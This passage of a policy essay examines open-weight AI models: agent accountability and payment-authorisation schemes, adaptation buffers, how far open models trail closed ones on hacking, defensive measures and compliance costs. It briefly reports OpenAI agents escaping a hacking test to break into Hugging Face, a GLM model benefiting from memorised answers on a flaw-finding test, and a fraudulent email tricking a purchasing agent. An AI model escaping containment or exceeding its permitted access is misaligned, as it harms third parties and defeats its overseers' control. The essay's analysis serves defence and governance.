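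A saboteur who doesn't care about the money is harder to stop. If 1,000 of 10,000 submissions are bad, checking about 30 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are bad, it takes about 2,600 checks for the same chance. Liu and Tsai's general rule is that the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the total number of submissions divided by the number of bad ones. Random checks therefore protect a network better against habitual cheats than against someone who submits only a few poisoned examples.

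Prime Intellect still ran the training cluster, the checkers and the coordinating software, all potential points of failure that the company hoped to remove by having machines coordinate directly. In the fully decentralised designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, participants would also check one another's work. These checks verify only that participants followed the training plan, so a group training a model to write malware could use them too.

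### Linking an agent to a responsible person

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools and standing instructions as well as its model, so verifying the model is not enough. Someone harmed by an agent needs to know who operates it, and an identifier can link the agent to its operator. Hu and Rong describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a company has checked the operator's identity documents, and at the other, the agent cannot be traced to a person. In between, the agent has only a cryptocurrency address, which shows that the same operator made two payments but not who that operator is.

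Agents are also easy to copy and change. An operator could run a thousand copies under one identifier, or register an agent and change its model the next day. Hu and Rong cite work by Douglas and colleagues on whether an AI's identity belongs to its weights, to one running copy or to the character it presents. For accountability, the identifier should cover all three by recording the hash of the model, the version of the agent's software and the running copy. It should also name a person who can stop the agent and has accepted legal responsibility for it.

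### A payment order from request to record

Identifying who is responsible for an agent does not prevent it from making a bad payment. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that agents should plan freely but be unable to carry out high-risk actions themselves. Institutions already treat doctors this way. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a pharmacist won't hand over a controlled drug without a valid prescription. The paper's examples are prescribing medicine and releasing software, but the same method would work for payments.

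Consider a furniture maker whose purchasing agent wants to pay a timber supplier €18,400.

1. *Request.* The agent tells the company's payment service the amount, the account and the invoice number. The service issues a random code for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. *Evidence.* The agent consults three independent sources. The accounting system confirms that the invoice matches an order and is unpaid. The supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. The finance manager approves the amount. Each signs its answer together with the code and an expiry time five minutes away.
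3. *Checks.* The payment service compares the signatures with the keys it has on file. It also makes sure that every answer carries the right code, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. *Decision.* The service applies a fixed rule: pay if the invoice is unpaid, the account is right and the manager has approved any sum above €10,000. Otherwise it refuses.
5. *Payment.* The service sends the money. The agent never has the company's banking password.
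6. *Record.* The service logs the request, the evidence and the decision, along with a hash of the previous entry. Anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain, and an auditor can recheck the signatures and the rule.

Suppose a criminal emails the agent to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent believes the message and asks to pay the new account. The bank's answer shows that the account doesn't belong to the supplier, so the service refuses the payment. This protection does not depend on which model the agent is running, so it still works when nobody can verify the model.

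The scheme has limits, most of which Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. A signature shows that a source gave an answer, but the source may have been hacked or may be wrong. A fact can also change within the five minutes. An agent could avoid asking the manager by splitting the bill into two payments of €9,200, each legitimate by itself. A rule about the total paid to a supplier each month would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem first. Collecting evidence also takes time, so the method suits large payments better than routine ones. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype but reports no measurements of its cost or error rate.

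### Hu and Rong's case for rules in protocols

The payment service can refuse because it controls the money, but an agent with its own cryptocurrency can pay anyone without the service's approval. Where no authority can reach an agent through a responsible person, Hu and Rong want to put the rules into protocols, the shared software rules that a network's machines follow.

Hu and Rong base this on a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A speed limit regulates something people can do anyway, and the police punish those who break it. The rules of chess define what counts as a move, so a chess program doesn't accept a rook that moves diagonally. A protocol can work like the rules of chess. They add that this approach puts moral responsibility on the people who design the network, and that it is more honest than issuing orders nobody will receive.

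Hu and Rong give two examples, both draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 would create public registers of agents' identities, reputations and test results. Under ERC-8183, software would hold a buyer's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job. Hu and Rong say neither standard is mature or widely used.

Rules of this kind give their authors a great deal of power, so Hu and Rong set four conditions for using them:

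- *Legitimacy.* The people who write the rules need some authority to do so. Many blockchain projects hold votes, but votes usually go with wealth, and few people take part.
- *Contestability.* People must be able to challenge and change a rule. This is difficult on a blockchain, whose designers made it hard to alter. Rules could expire on a set date unless the network renews them.
- *Transparency.* Publishing the code is not enough. The designers should explain in plain language what the rules do and what they sacrifice.
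- *Non-domination.* No person or group should be able to use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others. Under ERC-8183, for instance, an evaluator with no rivals could hold up everyone's payments.

The conditions are sensible, but Hu and Rong concede that no existing proposal meets all of them. Meeting them would also require institutions that can hear complaints and replace officials, and a network with no one in charge has no such institutions.

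### Who would make a network adopt such rules

Members of a network have good reason to adopt rules that protect them from one another. Buyers want their money back when an agent fails to do the work, and Prime Intellect didn't want to pay for fake results. ERC-8183 might spread for that reason alone. But members have much less reason to adopt rules that protect outsiders. If a buyer orders convincing fake bank letters and the agent delivers them, the evaluator can truthfully confirm that the job is done.

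An agent not registered under ERC-8004 could not build a reputation or appear in the register, but it could still deal with anyone who knew its address, so Hu and Rong's claim that the standard makes unidentified action impossible is too strong. They accept that both standards bind only the agents that use them and that agents may move to more permissive networks. They think the problem is manageable because governments can still instruct the relatively few people who build the underlying systems, including the makers of sealed hardware and the maintainers of blockchain software.

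That is plausible for hardware, which takes a factory to make, but less so for open software, because users can delete a rule from it. A government's best chance is probably with businesses that connect these networks to the ordinary economy, such as exchanges that turn tokens into euros and companies that rent out processors. They could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as intermediaries did with Tornado Cash.

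### What happens to privacy and open access

Most of the checks on models don't require anyone's name. A person can verify a signed download anonymously, and an auditor can write its own questions to test a host. Checking real customers' answers is more intrusive, because with TOPLOC the checker has to run the customer's text through the model again. A host that handles medical or legal questions should therefore have auditors use invented questions.

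Identity checks conflict with the anonymity and easy access that many users of open systems value. Some run agents without giving a name because they are journalists or dissidents, because they lack identity documents that a foreign company will accept, or because they dislike surveillance. A central register of agents' owners would help repressive governments and attract thieves. Joining it would also be easier for a large company than for a student.

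The conflict is smaller if the check depends on the action. Running a model at home would need no identifier. An agent that makes small payments could use a pseudonym backed by a deposit that its victims could claim. Large payments or large purchases of computing power would need a named person, whose name an independent registrar could keep and disclose only under a court order. This would end permissionless deployment for large transactions but keep it for nearly everything else.

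Criminals would still pay other people to register for them, as they already do with bank accounts, but this would make the crime more expensive and give investigators somebody to question. An agent that runs on its owner's computer and only sends emails would not go through any of these checks.

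## Preparing society for models that cannot be recalled

A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can avoid every check described so far. Governments can still make his targets harder to hurt. A software company can repair its flaws before he finds them, a hospital can keep copies of its records offline, and a bank can phone a customer before sending her savings to a new account. According to the resilience argument, dangerous capabilities will spread whatever regulators do, so policy should strengthen the potential targets.

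### Four versions of the argument

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it, the use causes initial damage, and that damage leads to wider losses. Release rules and safeguards act on development and availability. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the later events, through avoidance, defence and remedy. In a ransom attack on a small firm, for example, police can make ransoms harder to collect (avoidance), the firm can require a second proof of identity at login (defence), and it can restore its files from a backup without paying (remedy).

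Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction. They want more of it mainly because training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to cover more developers each year, including smaller ones and eventually perhaps individuals.

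In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its arrival in models anyone can download. During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. She compares restricting models indefinitely to nuclear controls in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She still supports short delays, which lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts, which let defenders start preparing earlier.

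Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the six-step method for estimating marginal risk, oppose restriction more strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society more fragile by creating single points of failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) lists what nuclear non-proliferation has required, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even then, enforcement depended on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, whereas copying a file of weights requires nothing so scarce.

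In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asks engineers to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as early detection of outbreaks and more secure software, and to prefer those that work without a central authority. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a more centralised approach, with defensive AI as a pillar of American strategy. The AI would learn what normal activity looks like and contain whatever deviates from it.

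A proposal to hold back one dangerous model for six months would probably divide these writers. Toner would accept it if defenders used the time to prepare, and Bernardi and colleagues expect restriction and adaptation to complement each other. Narayanan and Kapoor would first want strong evidence of danger. Buterin would worry about who controlled the model during the delay, though in 2025 he was willing to consider a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a last resort.

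Toner admits that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if the repairs are very hard to make. How well adaptation works against misuse therefore depends heavily on how much time defenders get. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

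### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched its performance. Epoch AI, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only hacking. The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that require ten years' experience. They also had models attack simulated company networks, including in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack they later used to test Kimi K3. They estimated that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released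 between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models on both hacking and general ability.

A newer estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag on hacking at six to seven months as of 16 October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

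| Tester | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

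Epoch and UK AISI used different tests, so the October figure is not evidence that open models are falling behind again. Each estimate is also less precise than it looks. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which suggests a lag of five to eight months. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model released three days after K2.6. Averaging over several models helps, but even if the average lag is four months, the lag for the next model may be shorter or longer.

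The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by a factor of almost two. It also noted that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose faulty copies may exaggerate the gap. Memorisation can also inflate a score. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memory would help the model less on a company's private code.

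In April, UK AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match that jump. By the end of the summer, there was some evidence of how long that would take.

### The buffer after Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview completed the whole of The Last Ones in April 2026. Adding UK AISI's lag gives a prediction for the first open model to do the same:

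> April + 4 months = August; April + 7 months = November

It happened sooner, on 27 July, when Kimi K3 became available for download. The model had completed the attack once when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. The buffer on this test was about three and a half months.

One success in ten attempts is a low bar, however, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, found that the model had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview more closely. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, the buffer was a little under five months.

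The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges. Anthropic's filters block most advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 little about attacks. If so, filters on closed models can slightly delay the same abilities in open ones. Such a delay has limits, because developers can also improve models through their own training. Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's gains to its own later training on programming.

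Price matters as well as ability. UK AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

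Organisations repair their systems slowly by comparison. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting. It estimated that organisations take about 55 days to fix half of them, counting from the day a fix becomes available. A rough formula for the rest assumes that the unrepaired share keeps halving at that rate:

> share still exposed = 0.5^(days available ÷ 55)

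If a software company needs 30 days to find a flaw using a closed model and write the fix, a buffer of three and a half months (107 days) leaves customers 77 days to install it, and 38% are still exposed when the open model arrives. A buffer of six and a half months gives them 168 days and leaves 12% exposed, so the extra three months reduce the number of exposed customers by about two-thirds. The formula underestimates how many flaws the slowest organisations leave open, since Verizon found about 8% still open after a year, whereas steady halving would leave 1%.

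Some flaws leave no buffer, because attackers can find them by reading the fix. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a correction to its code before users receive the update. In a report listed on its page about open models, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, to protect people who are slow to install it. This precaution protects them less once a cheap model can work out the flaw from the corrected code.

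Acting on a forecast would have given defenders more time. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might be able to help with complex intrusions. Its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A government that began preparing in December would have had more than seven months before K3's weights appeared, about twice as long as one that waited for Mythos Preview.

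The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) did not call on organisations to prepare until late June. Mozilla had already fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Criminals who download GLM-5.3 today cannot use those bugs against anyone who has updated Firefox. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open models means restricting Mythos no longer matters, but this undervalues what defenders did in the meantime.

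### Measures, owners and costs

A government can prepare with measures that work whichever model an attacker uses. The costs of the four below are known unevenly.

| Measure | Who has to act | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Developers of the strongest models | Little computing, but a lot of staff time for repairs |
| Maintenance of open-source software | Governments and companies that rely on it | About $16 million for 10,000 flaws, on the assumptions below |
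| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA, under a government rule | Mostly staff time to check suspicious orders |
| Incident reporting | Operators of essential services, AI developers | About $2.6 billion over 11 years for one American draft rule |

Early access means a developer gives a new model to people who maintain important software before anyone else can use it. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a programme called Daybreak. A developer of open models can do the same before it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good but complains that both companies later sold them as products. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may then be unable to afford the protection. Governments could pay for such groups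 to have access, or buy only from developers that give them free access.

Finding flaws is also becoming much faster than fixing them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared. Many of the people who receive reports of these flaws are unpaid. Defenders found at least 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. If each one takes a skilled programmer two days to fix at $800 a day, fixing them all would cost at least $16 million. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already funds this kind of maintenance. The money has to arrive before the reports do, because a maintainer new to a program cannot learn it in a week.

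DNA screening protects against someone who has a virus's genetic sequence and wants to build it. Few people can make long pieces of DNA themselves, so most order them. A seller that screens compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Many large sellers do this voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that does not. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI as a model. Those rules worked through federal research funding, so they would have missed private buyers, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A law that bound every DNA seller and every maker of desktop DNA printers would cover private buyers too. Attackers could still split an order among several sellers unless the sellers compared records.

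Incident reporting helps organisations learn from attacks on others. A 2022 American law requires operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the federal cybersecurity agency estimated that its 2024 draft rule would cost industry and government a total of about $2.6 billion over 11 years. A report on an AI-assisted attack should identify the model, whether anyone had altered it, and what the attacker could not have done without it. Regulators estimating the risk of releasing a model have had to guess how many attacks people will attempt with it and how much it will change their chance of success. A few hundred reports like this would give them figures to start from.

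These measures are of little use if nobody knows whether they are working. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience by first defining the outcome a society wants, then choosing indicators of the capacities that produce it. For hacking, one useful indicator would be the share of hospitals that install a critical security fix within two weeks.

### Whether open access helps defenders more

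The best-known example in favour of open access is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face. The safeguards on a leading commercial model blocked Hugging Face's investigators, because an attacker's and a victim's questions about an attack look much the same. The Indian Express reports that the investigators then used GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month before.

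This is good evidence that a defender can need a model that nobody else can switch off or filter. Hugging Face had no time to negotiate with a provider, and it could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines without sending evidence to another company. GLM-5.2 was sufficient even though it was about four months behind the strongest model at hacking. The attack came from closed models, so keeping weights private had not prevented it.

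But the case is weak evidence about whether defenders or criminals gain more. GLM-5.2 is equally available to criminals, and nobody has counted what they did with it. The problem also arose because a filter could not recognise a legitimate user, which a provider can fix by approving defenders in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. If Hugging Face had registered beforehand, it might not have needed an open model. Registration would help a small firm less if it had never heard of such a programme before it was attacked.

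Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated. He argues that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because they have different defenders in mind. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders can now win "decisively", which is believable for Mozilla because it has a security team, owns the code and can send an update to every user. The hospital runs other companies' software on machines it cannot restart during an operation. Open access to a capable model helps organisations like Mozilla, but it exposes the hospital to more attackers and gives its staff a tool they have no time to use.

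Defending against biological attacks is slow even when it is done well. Dario Amodei warns in a post for Anthropic that an attack could outpace the defence by years, and his example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. That programme had a vaccine approved for emergency use within a year, so the slow part was making enough doses and getting them to people, which AI does not obviously speed up. An open model could help many laboratories design vaccines, but people would still have to test them on volunteers, manufacture them and persuade the public to take them.

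Amodei assumes that models will make such an attack much easier. The trial with 153 novices found no large effect for the models of mid-2025, though it could not rule out a moderate one. An Astral Codex Ten essay adds that bioterrorists have mostly been ineffective. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero, and agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person. The essay predicts that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so small attacks would serve as a warning.

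That warning may never come, because attempts are so rare that none may occur while models are only moderately helpful. The essay responds that more people would attempt attacks as models improve. This is possible but hardly reassuring. Waiting for a first attack is tolerable when the likely loss is a few lives or a few billion dollars, but the first successful attack with a self-spreading virus could be catastrophic.

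### What follows for each field

For hacking, governments should plan on a short but usable buffer of three to five months from the day a closed model shows a dangerous new skill. They should start a repair campaign that day, with a published deadline. Most of the gain will come from getting fixes installed, so they should put more money into automatic updates and replacing machines that cannot take them than into finding more flaws. Delaying the publication of an open model's weights is useful if somebody is installing fixes in the meantime. Once the weights are out, defenders in Hugging Face's position benefit from having a capable open model ready on their own servers before an attack.

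Four to seven months is far too little time to develop and deliver a vaccine, so preparation has to begin before any model has the dangerous biological skill. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The most useful preparations do not depend on which organism an attacker picks. They include stockpiles of masks, monitoring for outbreaks, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. DNA screening is one of the few defences that could be in place within months. A developer that publishes a model with strong biological abilities before the slower defences exist is relying on attackers to be incompetent.

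For fraud and fake sexual images, the time to prepare before open models spread has already run out. People already have open models on their computers that can write a convincing letter from a bank or make a picture of a real person, and the next release will change little. Banks can hold large payments to new accounts for a day and share the cost when a customer loses money to fraud. Platforms can remove known images quickly and block new uploads of them.

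## Counting the costs to innovation, competition and the distribution of power

Developers of open models pay nothing for safeguards run by others, such as vaccine factories and checks by banks, but they do have to pay for tests, documentation and audits, which small developers may be unable to afford. The strong form of the innovation objection is that safety duties can stop volunteers and small firms from publishing models, just as a ban would.

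Opponents of restriction usually object to rules that single out open models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the harm such rules would do to innovation and liberty. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open weights would favour closed American systems and let other countries lead in open models. But a law that treats all developers alike can have the same effect if only large companies can afford to comply.

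### The same bill for a small and a large developer

Compliance costs about the same for small and large developers, because most of the work depends on the model. Testers who attack altered copies of a model, and biologists who grade its answers, need about as many hours for a start-up's model as for an equally capable one from a large company.

In this example with invented numbers, a law requires $2 million of work for each release: $1.2 million for independent tests, $500,000 for documentation and lawyers, and $300,000 for reporting incidents afterwards.

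| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Expected profit from the release | $1 million | $300 million |
| Compliance cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.04% |
| Profit after compliance | −$1 million | $298 million |

The small developer cancels the release. If other people would have gained $10 million from using the model free of charge, they lose that benefit. The large developer can easily absorb the cost, and it even comes out ahead if it was losing more than $2 million of sales to the small developer. This is a reason to be suspicious when a large laboratory asks for expensive rules.

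Much lower costs are enough to make volunteers give up. Someone who adapts models in the evenings may have no legal duties, but she would need a lawyer to confirm that, and a $5,000 legal opinion is more than most people will spend on a hobby. There are also many such people. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen. Testing them all at $2 million each would cost more than $300 billion.

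Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers in several ways, but each leaves a gap. The table also includes a cheap $20,000 first test that shows whether a model comes near a dangerous level of ability.

| Who must do the full $2 million of work | Small developer pays | Large developer pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $2 million | $2 million | Small developers give up or publish anonymously |
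| Developers with revenue above $500 million | Nothing | $2 million | A small firm can publish a dangerous model untested |
| Developers of models that fail the first test | $20,000, or $2.02 million after a failure | The same | The first test can miss a dangerous ability |
| The same, with public money for small developers | $20,000 | $20,000, or $2.02 million after a failure | A rich company can publish through a small one |

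The House draft of June 2026 uses a revenue threshold. Revenue is easy to check, but it is an especially poor guide to open developers because they give away their main product. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and hardly any sales would be exempt. The draft's audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast, so lawmakers would at least have an occasion to change the threshold.

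A threshold based on a model's capabilities places the burden on the models that pose the danger, but it would still cost a volunteer $20,000, which is too much. The law could let people who modify a model rely on the original developer's tests of altered copies. Only those who train the model much further, or add dangerous material, would need new tests.

Public money could pay for the full tests of small developers' models. If 30 such models a year failed the first test, their full tests would cost $60 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the same House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI has other work, so it would need more than $100 million a year, but not vastly more.

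The weight of this objection depends on the model. If the small developer's model would have caused $30 million of harm, its cancellation is a gain, however sympathetic the developer. But almost all of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives are probably harmless, so a law that makes their developers pay for tests adds almost no safety.

### What open models save their users

Estimating the cost of a restriction also requires estimating the value of the restricted models, usually starting with their price. Discussing the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when accessed through a paid API.

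Open weights push prices down because any company with servers can offer the same model. The Manhattan Institute points out that competition among these hosts drives the price towards the cost of computing. A closed laboratory has no such competition for its own model, although it has rivals with other models.

"Up to 30 times" is the largest price gap, and it is measured per token, whereas customers care about the cost of finished work. Suppose a closed model costs $15 per million tokens and an open one costs 50 cents. The closed model needs 100,000 tokens for a programming task and always succeeds. The open one needs 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average. Checking each attempt takes $2 of an employee's time. The finished task then costs $3.50 with the closed model and an average of $4.30 with the open one.

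| | Closed model | Open model | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $15.00 | $0.50 | 30 |
| Computing per attempt | $1.50 | $0.15 | 10 |
| Computing per finished task | $1.50 | $0.30 | 5 |
| Computing and checking per finished task | $3.50 | $4.30 | 0.8 |

The model that was 30 times cheaper per token ends up costing more. It would still be much cheaper for work that nobody has to check, such as sorting millions of support messages. Real cost ratios vary just as widely. In the British simulated-network tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than twice as much per run as GLM-5.2, but about 70 times as much as the weaker V4 Pro.

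Price is only part of the appeal. According to Uren, Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" while open-weight models offered full flexibility. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences (Apache 2.0 or MIT), compared with 29% of American open models of that size. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also keep its data there.

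Estimating the cost of a ban requires comparing the banned model with its best substitute, much as the marginal-risk method compares a new danger with existing ones. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month might pay $5,000 for a Chinese open model. If a comparable American open model costs 80 cents per million tokens, a ban would cost the company an extra $3,000 a month. If the only substitute is the closed model at $15 per million, the same usage would cost an extra $145,000 a month. In practice the company would use less or drop the product, so its true loss would be below $145,000. The cost of excluding Chinese models therefore depends mostly on whether anyone else offers good open ones.

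### What the usage figures miss

Uren also reports that in August 2026, 60% of token requests from America on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure includes non-Chinese open models and covers only one marketplace.

Other counts make this plausible. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, reports in *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* that Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens every week since 8 February. Worldwide, OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7–13 September. Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion of these (48%) and American ones for 21.8 trillion (17%), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). About a third were credited to neither country.

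Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that on another service, Vercel's AI Gateway, open models had a record 62% of tokens on 22 August and 54% three days later. Global Times is Chinese state media and has a strong incentive to choose a favourable week. A share that moves eight percentage points in three days is also a poor basis for policy.

OpenRouter has no record of companies that run a model's weights on their own servers, so the committees warn that routing data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. It also has no record of businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic under contract. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and switch to the cheapest, so its data probably overstates how far ordinary companies have moved to Chinese models.

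Tokens also differ from money. If open models carry 60% of the tokens and closed ones cost 30 times as much, the open models' share of spending is:

> 0.6 × 1 ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30) ≈ 5%

If closed models were only five times more expensive, the figure would be 23%. OhmyNews confirms that American models still lead in spending, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A free model can save its user a lot of money, so low spending on open models doesn't mean they have little value. But businesses still pay a lot for something open models don't give them.

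From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face and American models 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures that the Manhattan Institute cites. Downloads don't measure how much a model is used, since a person who deletes a model the next day counts as much as a bank that runs it for a year. Calculating a saving requires knowing what users would have done without the open model, and none of these figures shows that.

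### Dependence on Chinese models

Cheap models can become expensive once their users have no alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee argue that the Chinese government intends this. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised computing help to cover. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the same strategy that Huawei used in telecoms, with the weights given away to sell the products and services that go with them.

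The Chinese government has other motives as well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that China's idea of "general AI" centres on goals such as raising manufacturing productivity, with models tailored to particular industries. A government with that aim might subsidise free models even if no one abroad used them.

The comparison with Huawei is also weak because a network operator needed Huawei for spare parts and repairs, whereas a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it for as long as it likes, even if Moonshot closes or Beijing forbids further exports. Not being able to count on the next version is a real loss, since models age within months, but the company can keep using the old model while it looks for another. The committees think replacing a model can take months of work.

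Cursor, the coding platform built by Anysphere, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This suggests that a capable software company could feasibly give up these models. But SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor has an in-house replacement and a commercial reason to use it.

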